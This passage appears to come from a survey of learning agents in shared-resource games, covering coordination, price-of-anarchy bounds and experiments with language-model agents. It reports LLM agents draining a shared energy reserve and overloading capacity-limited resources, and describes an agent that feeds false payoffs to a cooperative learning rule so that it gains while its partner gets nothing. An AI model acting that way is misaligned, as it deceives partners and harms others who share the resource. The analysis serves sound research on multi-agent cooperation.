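But faster elimination can be bad for the agents. Wu and colleagues also tested their algorithm on George Akerlof's market for used cars, where sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers don't. Suppose good, medium and worthless cars are equally common. Buyers value them at $1,000, $500 and nothing, and sellers at $800, $400 and nothing. A buyer will pay at most the average, $500, so owners of good cars withdraw. The average falls to $250, so owners of medium cars withdraw too, and all the gains from trade are lost.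 Learners that discounted the past reached this collapse sooner than the standard ones.

Wang and colleagues instead search directly for one combination of surviving actions, starting from any combination. In each round, the agents take turns testing all their actions against the others' current actions, repeating each test often enough to average out the noise. Once all have finished, each agent switches to the action that did best for it. In the three-action game above, agents starting at Row 1 and Column 1 move to Row 2 and Column 1, then Row 2 and Column 2, then Row 3 and Column 2, and reach the best outcome, Row 3 and Column 3, in the fourth round.

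It works because elimination can remove a best response only after removing one of the actions it responds to, so each round of best responses survives at least one more round of elimination. If the full process takes L rounds, L rounds of best responses end at a combination in which every action survives. With N agents and A actions each, this takes about LNA/Δ² plays, up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the smallest payoff difference the agents care about. Finding out whether one particular action survives can take far more plays, because it may require checking nearly every combination of the others' actions. For ten agents with ten actions each, that is on the order of a billion combinations, while LNA is below 10,000.

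Wang and colleagues build on this procedure to learn approximate correlated and coarse correlated equilibria that use only surviving actions. But the procedure requires the other agents to keep their actions fixed while each agent experiments, which unrelated agents sharing a server will not do. The surviving combination it finds can also be a bad one. If three agents began with loads of 0 on the shared server, each would find that 6 is its best response, and the procedure would stop after one round with a welfare of minus 108.

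### Policies frozen at release

Everything so far assumes that agents keep adjusting to each other, but a frozen policy can reflect only the partners it had in training. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (October 2026), an agent that observes only its own rewards can discover the first round of elimination from data, because a dominated action does worse against every opponent, but later rounds depend on which actions the other agents have given up. The agent's training partners may not have given up the same actions as the agents it meets after release.

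Suppose a developer trains an agent alone on the shared server. It learns to choose a load of 6, the best response to an empty server, and earns 36. A second developer does the same. When the two agents share the server, their total load is 12 and both earn 0, although two agents trained together could have earned 16 each. Each agent learned the best policy for the conditions it trained in, but a load of 6 does not survive elimination in the two-agent game, so no rational agent would choose it against a rational partner.

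A policy can also survive elimination and still fail. Suppose an agent trained among adopters of the new protocol meets one trained among non-adopters. Both agents' actions are rationalizable, but the adopter receives 0. If it were still learning, its regret of 3 per round would soon lead it to switch. The non-adopter receives 3, as it did in training, so its owner has no reason to suspect a problem.

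Researchers measure this kind of mismatch by comparing self-play, in which policies from the same training run play together, with cross-play, in which policies from separate runs play together. If half the training runs in the protocol game ended with each protocol, the average payoff per agent would be 3.5 in self-play and 2.5 in cross-play. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training agents to do well with partners they have never encountered.

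The gap can be very large. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, compare results on Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which two agents share one score. One set comes from standard reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) in self-play. In the other, Claude Fable 5.1, a language model from Anthropic, wrote each policy as a computer program, tested it against itself and revised it. The average scores on the six kitchen layouts were:

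| Layout | Standard learner, self-play | Standard learner, cross-play | Fable's programs, self-play | Fable's programs, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 200 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 | 40 | 212 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | 134 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | 158 | 130 |
| Test-time Simple | 145 | −81 | 174 | 172 |
| Test-time Wide | 194 | −30 | 231 | 218 |

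Standard learners settle on arbitrary habits that only their own training partners share. The language model had instructions to write policies that would work with independently made partners, but saw none while it worked. Some of its programs also form conventions during play, so a frozen policy can still adjust to a new partner. The gap remained on the last layout for programs by another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, which fell from 209 in self-play to 120 in cross-play.

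These results are encouraging for coordination between agents, with some reservations. Separate runs of one language model share everything that model has learned, so they are not fully independent. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) raises a similar objection to cross-play tests in general, since agents with the same architecture may have implicit knowledge of each other. But Chirra and colleagues found that programs by models from different families also worked together. Memorised solutions seem unlikely to explain the results, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of the six layouts, yet its programs also beat every earlier method in cross-play.

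Other evidence suggests that differences in code matter less than one might expect. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained 176 policies for Yokai, a cooperative card game, using 22 variants of one training program. All the variants used Other-Play, a method that discourages conventions based on arbitrary labels. Policies from different runs of the same variant scored 4.89 together on average, and policies from different variants scored 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. However, the researchers first discarded the 11 variants that did poorly in self-play, and the remaining ones shared a training method, so the result is weak evidence about developers who choose different methods.

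In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, how well agents play with new partners depends on how they were trained. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports that agents trained in the standard way did far worse with partners from other training runs, while agents trained to be risk-averse about their partners' behavior lost less. Language models that choose each move themselves may avoid the sharp drop. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) mixed two models that averaged 14.9 and 11.3 when playing with copies of themselves, and found preliminary evidence that mixed teams score between those averages.

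Some tasks leave little room for arbitrary habits. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving policies from five separate runs succeeded about as often with each other as with their own copies. Where the task doesn't settle a convention, such as which side to pull over to for an emergency vehicle, developers could agree on one in advance. Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents a written description of conventions that human Hanabi players use, and the programs the agents wrote outperformed earlier zero-shot methods when paired with an unfamiliar bot that follows the same conventions.

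The cooking and card games all give the agents a common score, so they test for miscoordination, not conflict. A small gap between self-play and cross-play means only that unfamiliar partners do about as well together as familiar ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, policies that always defect have no gap, and each agent receives 1 with every partner it meets.

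## What efficiency can be guaranteed without equilibrium?

Agents with vanishing regret may never settle at an equilibrium, and some no-regret algorithms allow dominated actions. But in a large class of games, there is a limit to how much efficiency such agents can lose on average. The limit comes from research on how much worse traffic is when drivers act selfishly than when they follow a central plan.

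Most of that research uses congestion games, in which each agent picks a combination of resources, such as servers or the roads that make up a route. A resource's cost to each user depends only on how many agents use it, and an agent's cost is the sum over the resources it picks. The price of anarchy is the sum of all agents' costs in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest attainable sum. In games with payoffs, it is the highest attainable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. For the shared server, this ratio is 36/32, or 1.125, with two agents and 36/27, or about 1.33, with three.

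### From equilibrium to low regret

Many bounds on the efficiency of the worst equilibrium also apply to agents that never reach one, as long as the agents have low regret. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) shows that many proofs of such bounds use the equilibrium assumption in only one step, and that low regret is enough for that step.

Let C(s) be the total cost of an outcome s, and let e be the efficient outcome. Each agent would incur some cost if it alone switched from its action in s to its action in e. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if the sum of these costs over all agents is never more than λC(e) + μC(s). Small values of λ and μ mean that agents can do each other only limited harm.

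If s is an equilibrium, no agent gains by its switch, so C(s) is at most the sum. Therefore:

C(s) ≤ λC(e) + μC(s), and so C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(e), provided μ is below 1.

Now suppose the agents play many rounds and never settle. External regret compares each agent's play with every fixed action, including always playing its part of e. If regret vanishes, the agent's average cost is eventually no higher than it would have been under that fixed action. The first step therefore holds on average over the rounds, and the rest of the proof gives the same bound for the average total cost. The agents don't need to know e or each other's costs, or use the same algorithm, so the result suits agents from separate developers.

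The best-known case is affine costs, where a resource with x users costs each of them ax + b, with a and b at least 0. Take a resource with cost x that has z users in s and y users in e. Each of the y agents that would switch to it finds at most z + 1 users there, so their combined cost is at most y(z + 1). For whole numbers y and z, this is at most (5/3)y² + (1/3)z², where y² and z² are the resource's total costs in e and s. Summing over the resources gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the bound is (5/3)/(2/3), or 5/2. Other values of a and b give the same bound. The average total cost for low-regret agents on such a network is therefore at most 2.5 times the minimum, for any number of agents and any network structure.

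In some networks, an equilibrium has exactly 2.5 times the lowest possible total cost. In one example, three agents each choose between a short route through two resources and a long route through three, and the cost of using a resource is the number of agents on it. If all take their short routes, no resource is shared and each agent has a cost of 2. If all take their long routes, each agent shares two of its three resources with one other agent and has a cost of 5. An agent that switched alone to its short route would share one resource with two other agents and the other with one, so its cost would still be 3 + 2 = 5. The long routes are therefore an equilibrium, with a total cost of 15 instead of 6.

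But that equilibrium is very fragile. Piliouras and colleagues point out that each agent there is indifferent between its short and long routes. As soon as either of the other agents moves to its own short route, an agent's long route costs 2 more than its short one. They prove that agents who learn by steadily following the payoff gradient move away from this equilibrium from any starting point where they all randomise, so 2.5 is too pessimistic for such learners.

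Some bounds on the price of anarchy do not extend to low-regret learners. When agents each choose one of several parallel roads whose delays are affine in traffic, equilibria without randomisation have a total delay of at most 4/3 of the minimum. Randomised equilibria can exceed that ratio, so no smoothness proof can give 4/3. Roughgarden's other exception is games in which agents pay to build links and incur an infinite cost if the network becomes disconnected. A single agent's switch can disconnect the network, so no finite λ and μ satisfy the smoothness condition.

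### The same argument on the shared server

The 5/2 bound does not cover the shared-server game, where agents choose amounts and payoffs can be negative, but a similar argument works there. Let D be the gap between the total load in a given round and the equilibrium total. The gains each agent would get by switching alone to its equilibrium load add up to exactly D². An agent's average gain from switching to any fixed load is at most its average regret, so the average of D² is at most the sum of the agents' average regrets. As regret vanishes, the total load stays close to the equilibrium total in almost every round.

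With three agents, low regret brings average welfare to 27, a big improvement on elimination, which left every outcome from 36 down to −108 possible. Low regret also rules out the behavior of the agents that alternated between loads of 2 and 4. Their total load was always 3 away from 9, so D² was 9 in every round, and each agent would have gained 3 per round on average from a constant load of 3.

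The agents still get only the equilibrium level. With n agents, that is 144n/(n + 1)², which is 11.9 for ten agents and 1.4 for a hundred, out of a possible 36. The price of anarchy on the shared server therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents, while on a network with affine costs it never exceeds 2.5. When many agents share a server of this kind, guaranteeing low regret comes close to guaranteeing that they waste nearly all of what is available.

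### What low regret does not guarantee

The smoothness bound limits only the average total cost. Roughgarden notes that vanishing regret is compatible with wild oscillation over long periods. The bound also doesn't guarantee fairness, because two agents with costs of 1 and 9 have the same total as two with costs of 5 each.

Frozen policies don't necessarily have low regret. The two agents that each trained alone on the shared server and then met, both with a load of 6, have a regret of 9 in every round. But the bound loosens only gradually as regret rises. With affine costs, the average total cost is at most 2.5 times the minimum plus 1.5 times the sum of the agents' average regrets. A road operator who logs traffic could calculate these regrets, even for frozen agents, by using the log to work out what every other route would have cost. If each agent is always within 10% of its lowest possible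 cost given what the others do, the bound rises only from 2.5 to about 2.9.

### A ratio that depends on how costs are written

Piliouras and colleagues object to the ratio itself. In one of their examples, drivers choose between two identical roads, and each driver's delay equals the number of drivers on the same road. With 100 drivers, an even split gives each a delay of 50. If all 100 take one road, each has a delay of 100, twice the optimum and so within the factor of 2.5 that counts as approximately optimal. Yet any driver could have secured an expected delay of 50.5 by choosing a road with a coin toss, whatever the others did.

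This is a fair criticism of treating 2.5 as a standard of good behavior, but low-regret drivers would not crowd onto one road. A driver without regret has an average cost of at most 50.5 in this game, which puts the total within 1% of the optimum, so the general bound is loose here. Piliouras and colleagues also consider the equilibrium in which all the drivers randomise evenly. They show that the drivers gain nothing there from their common interest in avoiding each other, because each driver's cost is as high as independently randomising opponents could make it if they were trying to hurt it.

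Their more serious objection is to the requirement that b be at least 0. In the earlier example, two agents choose between two roads, and each has a cost of 1 alone or 2 if they share. In the coin-toss equilibrium each agent's average cost is 1.5, which is 1.5 times the optimum. Subtracting 0.99 from every cost changes no agent's incentives, and standard learners behave exactly as before, but the average cost becomes 0.51 and the optimum 0.01, a ratio of 51. The ratio grows without bound as the subtracted amount approaches 1. The 5/2 theorem doesn't apply to these games because the cost is now x − 0.99, which makes b negative.

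Negative values of b can arise in ordinary settings. Piliouras and colleagues give the example of a machine that needs one second for its first task and two for each later one, because it must reset in between. It takes 2x − 1 seconds to complete x tasks, which is positive whenever there is at least one task. Curves that engineers fit to measured delays can also easily have a negative constant.

Learners may rarely end up at the worst equilibrium. To test this, Piliouras and colleagues weight each equilibrium by the share of starting points from which replicator dynamics lead to it. In the coin-toss game, almost every starting point leads to the efficient split, so the average ratio is 1, and the ratio of 51 describes an outcome that learners leave. In another game, each agent has a cost of 1 in the good equilibrium and 2 in the bad one. About 74% of starting points lead to the good equilibrium,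 for an average ratio of 1.26. Subtracting a constant from every cost leaves the percentages unchanged, but the ratio again grows without limit as that constant approaches 1.

Roughgarden's theorem remains correct for the costs it covers, but the ratio is arbitrary unless zero cost has a definite meaning, such as no time spent waiting. The difference between the actual and the lowest cost doesn't depend on where zero is set. In the coin-toss game, it is 0.5 per agent before and after the subtraction.

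### Learning too fast in a large population

Traffic models often treat each driver as negligibly small, which improves the guarantees. For affine costs, *Learning in Games* (2016) gives a price of anarchy (the worst equilibrium's cost divided by the optimal cost) of 1.33, compared with 2.5 for a finite number of agents. If costs grow with the p-th power of traffic, the price of anarchy grows only about as fast as p / log p.

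Piliouras and colleagues show that actual learners can do far worse. They consider two identical roads, each with a cost equal to the p-th power of its traffic. In equilibrium half the drivers take each road, which is also the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1. The drivers use multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm that shifts probability toward the road that had the lower cost in the last round. How strongly they react depends on a number a, roughly the learning rate times the number of drivers to the power p.

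If a is above 2^(p+1)/p, the drivers overreact, and almost every starting point leads to a cycle in which most of them crowd onto one road, find it slow, and switch to the other. For cubic costs, the threshold is about 5.3. Traffic settles at an even split when a = 5, but when a = 6, the share on the first road alternates between about 10% and 90%, and the average cost is about 5.2 times the optimum. As a grows further, the ratio approaches 2^p, or 8 for cubic costs.

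This does not contradict the smoothness bound, because these drivers have regret. In a cycle between exactly 10% and 90%, the average driver's cost is 0.656 (where a road that carries everyone has cost 1), while a driver that stayed on one road would average 0.365. Multiplicative weights has low regret only if the learning rate is small compared with the largest possible cost, and here the rate is too high.

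On the two cubic roads, drivers can restore convergence by learning more slowly, at any fixed rate that keeps a below the threshold. But this rate has to fall in inverse proportion to the p-th power of the population, so if the number of drivers on cubic roads doubles, each must learn at an eighth of the speed. If drivers set their rates for the busiest day, they react far too weakly on a quiet one. Setting the rate well also requires knowing how many drivers there are and how steeply costs rise, which separate developers usually won't know.

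Bigger networks take longer too. With m routes, standard algorithms with falling learning rates need a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as m to the power 2p before their guarantee becomes useful. For cubic costs (p = 3), doubling the number of routes multiplies this lower bound by 64. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) also acknowledges that average costs become nearly optimal in the long run, but too slowly to be of much use in games with many agents.

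The 2^p result holds only if the roads are identical and all drivers update simultaneously and learn at the same fixed rate. A driver that noticed the alternation could take the nearly empty road every time, and enough such drivers would break the cycle. But overreaction does not require identical roads or this particular algorithm. Piliouras and colleagues also construct a network with two different roads and drivers that learn by gradient descent, where the share on one road goes from 0.1 to 0.7 to 0.9 and back to 0.1. By a theorem of Li and Yorke, a cycle of length three implies that other starting points lead to chaos.

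### A learning rule built for efficiency

If ordinary learners can at best be kept near the equilibrium level, perhaps a specially designed rule could reach the efficient outcome, with no move order and no binding promises. Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, found one that requires no communication. Each agent sees only its own actions and payoffs. It remembers a baseline action with the payoff it brought, and is in one of two moods, content or discontent. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ε a small number, the rule works as follows:

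1. A content agent repeats its baseline action. Very rarely, with a probability of ε to a power at least as large as the number of agents, it tries something else.
2. If it repeats its baseline action and gets the usual payoff, it stays content. If anything has changed, it takes the new action and payoff u as its baseline. It is then content with probability ε^(1 − u), and otherwise discontent.
3. A discontent agent picks an action at random and becomes content with the same probability, ε^(1 − u).

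Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which both agents receive 0.5 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect, while a lone defector receives 0.8 and its partner 0. If ε is 0.01 and two discontent agents happen to cooperate, the chance that both become content is 0.01^(0.5 + 0.5), or 1%. If only one defects, the chance is 0.01^(1 + 0.2), or 0.4%, and if both defect, it is 0.06%. The exponent is the number of agents minus their welfare, so the agents are most likely to settle on the outcome with the highest welfare. As ε approaches 0, they spend almost all their time at that outcome.

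A content cooperator occasionally tries defecting and receives 0.8, but its partner's payoff drops to 0, which almost certainly makes the partner discontent. The partner then starts acting at random, which changes the defector's payoff and most likely makes the defector discontent too. Cooperation is strictly dominated in this game, and this rule does better than adaptive learners because it does not drop dominated actions.

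The mechanism requires the game to be interdependent, meaning that from any outcome, every group of agents can change the payoff of somebody outside the group. The protocol game is not interdependent, because an agent that keeps the old protocol receives 3 whatever the other does. Matching markets are not interdependent either, according to *Learning Optimal Stable Matches in Decentralized Markets with Unknown Preferences* (2024). The mechanism can also be too slow. With ten agents and ε = 0.01, a content agent experiments at most once in 10²⁰ rounds, so a group that settles on a poor outcome could stay there longer than any deployment lasts.

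### One agent that does not follow the rule

Such a rule suits a wind farm, because each turbine slows the wind for those behind it and nobody has an accurate model of the effect. One company owns all the turbines and can install the same rule in each. In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) asked what happens if a single agent doesn't follow the rule.

If one agent acts at random, perhaps because it is broken, the others stay discontent, and the group plays every combination of actions equally often. In the prisoner's dilemma above, welfare falls from 1 to 0.75.

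An agent that always plays the same action can do damage even if the action is part of the efficient outcome. If one agent in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperates, it doesn't react when the other tries defecting, so the other keeps its payoff of 0.8 and learns to defect. Shah and Marden's example with three agents is worse. Once the third agent is stuck on one action, the first receives 0.1 from one of its own actions and 0 from the other, whatever the second does. The first agent learns to take the 0.1 and cannot find out that this lowers the second agent's payoff by 0.8.

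No rule that uses only an agent's own actions and payoffs can fix the problem in every game. The first agent cannot distinguish the game above from another in which taking the 0.1 is the efficient choice. Any such rule must behave the same way in both, so it makes the inefficient choice in one of them.

A self-interested agent can also exploit the rule. Shah and Marden prove that if a rule uses only an agent's own actions and payoffs, and leads to efficient outcomes in every interdependent game when everyone follows it, then in some game an agent gains by switching to another rule. In their proof, the agent runs the same rule but feeds it false payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could enter 0.9 when it receives 0.8, 0.02 when it receives 0.5, and 0.01 when it receives 0.2. The pair then behaves as if these were the agent's real payoffs. The total payoff appears to be 0.52 when both cooperate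 and 0.9 when this agent defects alone, so the pair settles on the second outcome. The agent receives 0.8 instead of 0.5, and its partner receives 0.

The theorem shows only that at least one such game exists. If all agents had identical payoffs, the efficient outcome would be best for everyone and no agent would gain by deviating. The theorem also covers only long-run outcomes and deviation by a single agent. But the proof uses an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so the problem arises in just the kind of conflict that the rule was supposed to solve.

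When separate companies choose the learning rules, that choice becomes a game of its own. If both companies cheat in the way just described, the two lopsided outcomes look equally good to the group, which spends half its time in each, and each agent averages 0.4. The long-run payoffs are then:

| | Other follows the rule | Other feeds it false payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
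| Feed it false payoffs | 0.8, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both companies have reason to cheat and end up with 0.4 instead of 0.5.

Shah and Marden suggest that communication or coordination may make such rules more robust, since their agents have no way to detect a deviant. Menon and Baras (2013), in *A Distributed Learning Algorithm with Bit-valued Communications for Multi-agent Welfare Optimization*, had already developed a version in which agents exchange one-bit messages. Messages could help against a broken agent, which the others might learn to recognise, but not against the cheat, whose messages would match its false payoffs. To catch it, the others would need independent evidence of the payoffs it really receives.

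## What happens when learning agents share a resource in experiments?

The theory so far allows a wide range of outcomes, even for three agents on one server. Experiments show which outcomes particular agents reach, and can help explain why efficiency is lost. One possible cause is that each agent gains from overuse whatever the others do. Another is that there are several equilibria, and the agents are stuck in a bad one or unable to settle on one. The agents may also fail to foresee that the resource will run out, or similar models may all make the same mistake at the same time.

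### Commuters who learn at different speeds

In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) simulated 200 commuters who choose their routes by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each commuter keeps an estimate of how good each route is and adjusts it after every trip, with the learning rate setting the size of the adjustment. Commuters usually take the route that looks best but sometimes try a random one, less often as the simulation goes on. They all choose simultaneously in each of 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated each simulation 40 times.

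The price of anarchy describes equilibria, so it is of little use while commuters are still learning. Michailidis and colleagues therefore define the Price of Learning as the expected total cost of the commuters' current policies divided by the lowest attainable total cost. If it is 1.2 in round 500, the expected total cost in that round is 20% higher than necessary.

One of the two networks is based on Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down. In the classic version, 200 drivers choose between two routes. Each route has one stretch that always takes 1 unit of time and another whose time equals the share of all drivers using it. Half the drivers take each route, each trip takes 1.5, and the total is 300. Then a planner adds a link that takes no time to cross and lets drivers combine the two variable stretches. A variable stretch never takes longer than 1, so the new route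 is never slower than the old ones. All 200 drivers take it, each trip takes 2, and the total rises to 400.

Michailidis and colleagues report the same totals, an equilibrium cost of 400 against an optimum of 300, for a version with two starting points and 100 commuters at each. The delay formulas printed in the paper would give an equilibrium cost of 400 even without the link, so the totals presumably come from the classic layout. When all commuters learned at the same rate, the total cost settled between the optimum and the equilibrium, and the two groups had similar travel times. When one group learned up to five times as fast as the other, with the average rate kept the same, the Price of Learning hardly changed, but the faster group had shorter trips and kept that advantage to the end.

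The other network is a simplified Amsterdam metro, with commuters travelling from the west and the east to Central station. Its three versions are the network before the North–South line opened in 2018, the current one, and one with a hypothetical extra link in the west. The equilibrium is efficient in all three, so any inefficiency comes from learning alone. In equilibrium, each extension also makes the network fairer:

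| Network | Total cost in equilibrium | Extra cost per western commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line | 9,700 | 27.00 |
| With the North–South line | 7,349 | 13.75 |
| With the extra western link | 6,648 | 4.52 |

Commuters with equal learning rates eventually reached the efficient total, after a long inefficient stretch. Agents from separate developers, however, will rarely learn at equal rates. When the commuters' rates differed, they still reached the efficient total in the two smaller networks, but took thousands of rounds longer if one group learned five times as fast. In the largest network, which looks best in equilibrium for both efficiency and fairness, some combinations of rates left a permanent loss. Fading exploration may be part of the reason, because a commuter that no longer tries other routes is nearly a frozen policy and keeps whatever habit it had when it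 stopped.

### A reserve that runs out

An overfished stock may not recover, unlike a congested road, which empties every night. In GovSim, a 2024 test, groups of language models shared a renewable resource, and most groups failed to preserve it. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) then examined when depletion begins and whether the agents could have avoided it.

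In their experiment, four copies of one language model each manage a household's electricity. Each household produces a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needs 10 kWh at night. It can store its surplus or give it to a shared reserve, and at night it can switch off some of its demand or draw on the reserve. If all four households store everything, each still lacks 2.75 kWh a night, for a total of 11 kWh. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh, starts at 30 and refills by itself, fastest when half full and not at all when empty. If requests exceed what is left, every household gets the same fraction of its request and buys the rest from the grid.

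The households act simultaneously, cannot communicate, and see the current state of the reserve but not each other's past requests. The prompt told each agent to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted, and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve for everyone. Runs lasted 24 rounds, which the agents did not know. There were 180 runs in all, ten for each of three models in six conditions. In the four main conditions, only the speed of refilling changed. The table shows how far the reserve was below half full on average, as a share of the half-full level:

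| Fastest refill per round, against a need of 11 kWh | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

In the last condition, the agents nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, after an average of 14 to 20 rounds depending on the model. They did hold back somewhat, since the reserve would have been empty by the tenth round if every household had drawn 2.75 kWh each night. They needed to save only a little more, because a half-full reserve falls short of the group's need by 1.83 kWh a round, less than 5% of what the four households use at night.

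Selfishness alone does not explain the depletion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed what a planner acting for the whole group would do, and what four households would do if each maximised only its own service. When service one round later counts for 95% as much as service now, the planner and the selfish households both preserve the reserve in every condition. When it counts for 90%, the selfish households drain it, with shortfalls of 0.356 and 0.582 in the two scarce conditions, almost exactly Grok's results. The agents behaved like impatient optimisers, but the experiment cannot show whether they planned poorly, misunderstood how the reserve refills, or failed to coordinate. They also saw only the current state, which makes a slow decline hard to notice.

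Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this overuse self-defeating. Whether it is depends partly on how long the households expect to need the reserve. Keeping the reserve half full for 24 rounds would have meant switching off 1.83 kWh of demand a round, or 44 kWh in total. In the researchers' payoff formula, switching off a kWh lowers the payoff half as much as buying one from the grid, so this is equivalent to buying 22 kWh. On average, the GPT groups bought 17 kWh, the Grok groups 28 and the Gemini groups 40, on top of any demand they switched off. The GPT groups may therefore have lost nothing within the 24 rounds, but they would have started any later rounds with an empty reserve.

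### Programs in large groups

Groups of four copies are much smaller than the group of users on a busy public server. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied larger groups by asking language models to write their strategies as programs, with a prompt calling for either collective or selfish behaviour. The programs then played 20 rounds of simultaneous moves in groups of 4 to 256. Each program could react to what others did, but its rule never changed, so the experiment directly tests policies frozen at release.

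The researchers used three games, in which losses have different causes:

- In the public goods game, each agent keeps 1 unit or contributes it, and the group shares double the contributions equally. A contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 and 0.03 in a group of 64, so keeping the unit is dominant in any single round.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group gives up 1 unit. It is an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, and another for exactly half to contribute, which is efficient. The difficulty is settling who contributes.
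- In the common pool game, agents harvest a stock lightly or heavily. If all harvest lightly, the stock recovers fully each round and each agent earns 40 over the game. If all harvest heavily, they destroy the stock in the first round and earn 4 each.

In the collective risk game, programs written by GPT-5 Mini did extremely badly in groups of 16 or more because their conventions clashed. Some programs followed a rota in which, for instance, even-numbered agents contributed in even rounds. The others were not written to follow the rota, and when they failed to keep to it, the rota programs stopped contributing as a punishment.

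Willis and colleagues also simulated how users might choose among such agents. Each simulated user picks a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude, compares its payoff with that of a random other user, and tends to copy whoever did better. After 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs, welfare on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best (100%) was:

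| Group size | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

In groups of 64, no more than 19% of users still asked for collective behaviour. The common pool game shows why size matters. If one agent harvests heavily while the rest hold back, the next round's stock shrinks by 16% in a group of 4 but by less than 1% in a group of 64, so heavy harvesting in a large group barely reduces what the agent can harvest next. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of collective programs, which then do well enough that others copy them.

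These simulated users ignore brand loyalty and the cost of switching, so the percentages are not forecasts. But the results give less reason to hope that owners will correct mistakes when they replace their agents. When owners in large groups copy whichever agent earned the most, selfish programs spread and everyone earns less.

### Too many requests at once

Some resources fail suddenly when too many agents request them. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* reports 43 runs of a game with such a resource, in which three or four commercial language models choose simultaneously for 30 to 100 rounds. As in Johnson's game, an agent gains a point if it requests the resource and there is enough for everyone who asked, or if it holds back when there isn't. Otherwise it loses a point. With four agents and room for two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Pro overloaded the resource in 72.5%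 of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 53.8%. Four agents that each decided by coin toss would overload it in 31.25% of rounds on average.

The coin toss is a demanding benchmark because self-interested agents would not stick to it. If the other three toss coins, an agent wins half the time by requesting and only one time in eight by holding back. In the equilibrium where all four use the same probability, each requests about 65% of the time, and they overload the resource in 57% of rounds. By that standard, the smaller models did about as well as equilibrium play, and only the larger ones did worse. In another equilibrium, three agents always request and one never does, so the resource is always overloaded. None of the three gains by withdrawing, because the remaining two requests would then fit and the agent that held back would still lose a point. Much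 of the overload could therefore come from the incentives and the multiple equilibria, without any agent reasoning incorrectly.

The paper also proposes that similar models respond to the same history in the same way and so act together, but its own measurements give this explanation little support. The mathematics is sound. If the choices of N agents have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of total demand is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent agents, so a correlation of 0.5 among four agents multiplies it by 2.5. In the experiments, however, when three agents had the same personality prompt and there was room for one, their choices were almost uncorrelated. Overload still ranged from 25% of rounds for cautious agents to 89% for optimistic ones. Three independent agents that each request 80% of the time would overload the resource in about 90% of rounds, so high average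 demand is enough to explain the optimists' result.

Johnson tested joint movement more directly in an experiment with seven small models. He ran each version 20 times for 500 rounds at every capacity from one to six. In one version, agents could also sense the others and join those with a similar tendency to follow or oppose their forecasts. They typically split into two opposing blocs of three, with one agent left over. This limits how many agents move together, and at a capacity of two it cut overload by about 12 percentage points compared with adaptive agents that couldn't form blocs. At higher capacities, the blocs made overload slightly worse. Johnson programmed the grouping rule himself, so the experiment shows how blocs affect demand, but not that language models would form them.

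Two of Johnson's conclusions need qualifying. He recommends identical, simple agents when capacity is scarce, but he calculated that result rather than testing it in a run. The calculation assumes that each agent requests independently, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. An agent can do this only if it knows both numbers, and Johnson's language models knew neither. He also finds that some agents profit while the system fails. With room for one, agents in the bloc-forming version overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, yet those that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Only agents that hold back can win an overloaded round, so these agents won mostly by going without the resource.

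### Restraint that depends on the prompt

Language models sometimes limit their use of a shared resource. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Gemini Pro play essentially the shared-server game, with 15 in place of 12. In equilibrium, two agents each choose a load of 5 and receive 25, but each would receive about 28 if both chose the optimal load of 3.75. In one run they describe, both agents began at 5. One cut its load to 4, the other followed a round later, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. When the experimenters made one agent raise its load to 5.625, the other raised its own to 5, then returned to 3.75 once its partner had cut back.

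Self-interested agents that meet repeatedly can maintain restraint because an agent that takes more now can lose more later if its partner retaliates. The threat of retaliation deters less when few rounds remain, and the agents did abandon restraint in the last rounds.

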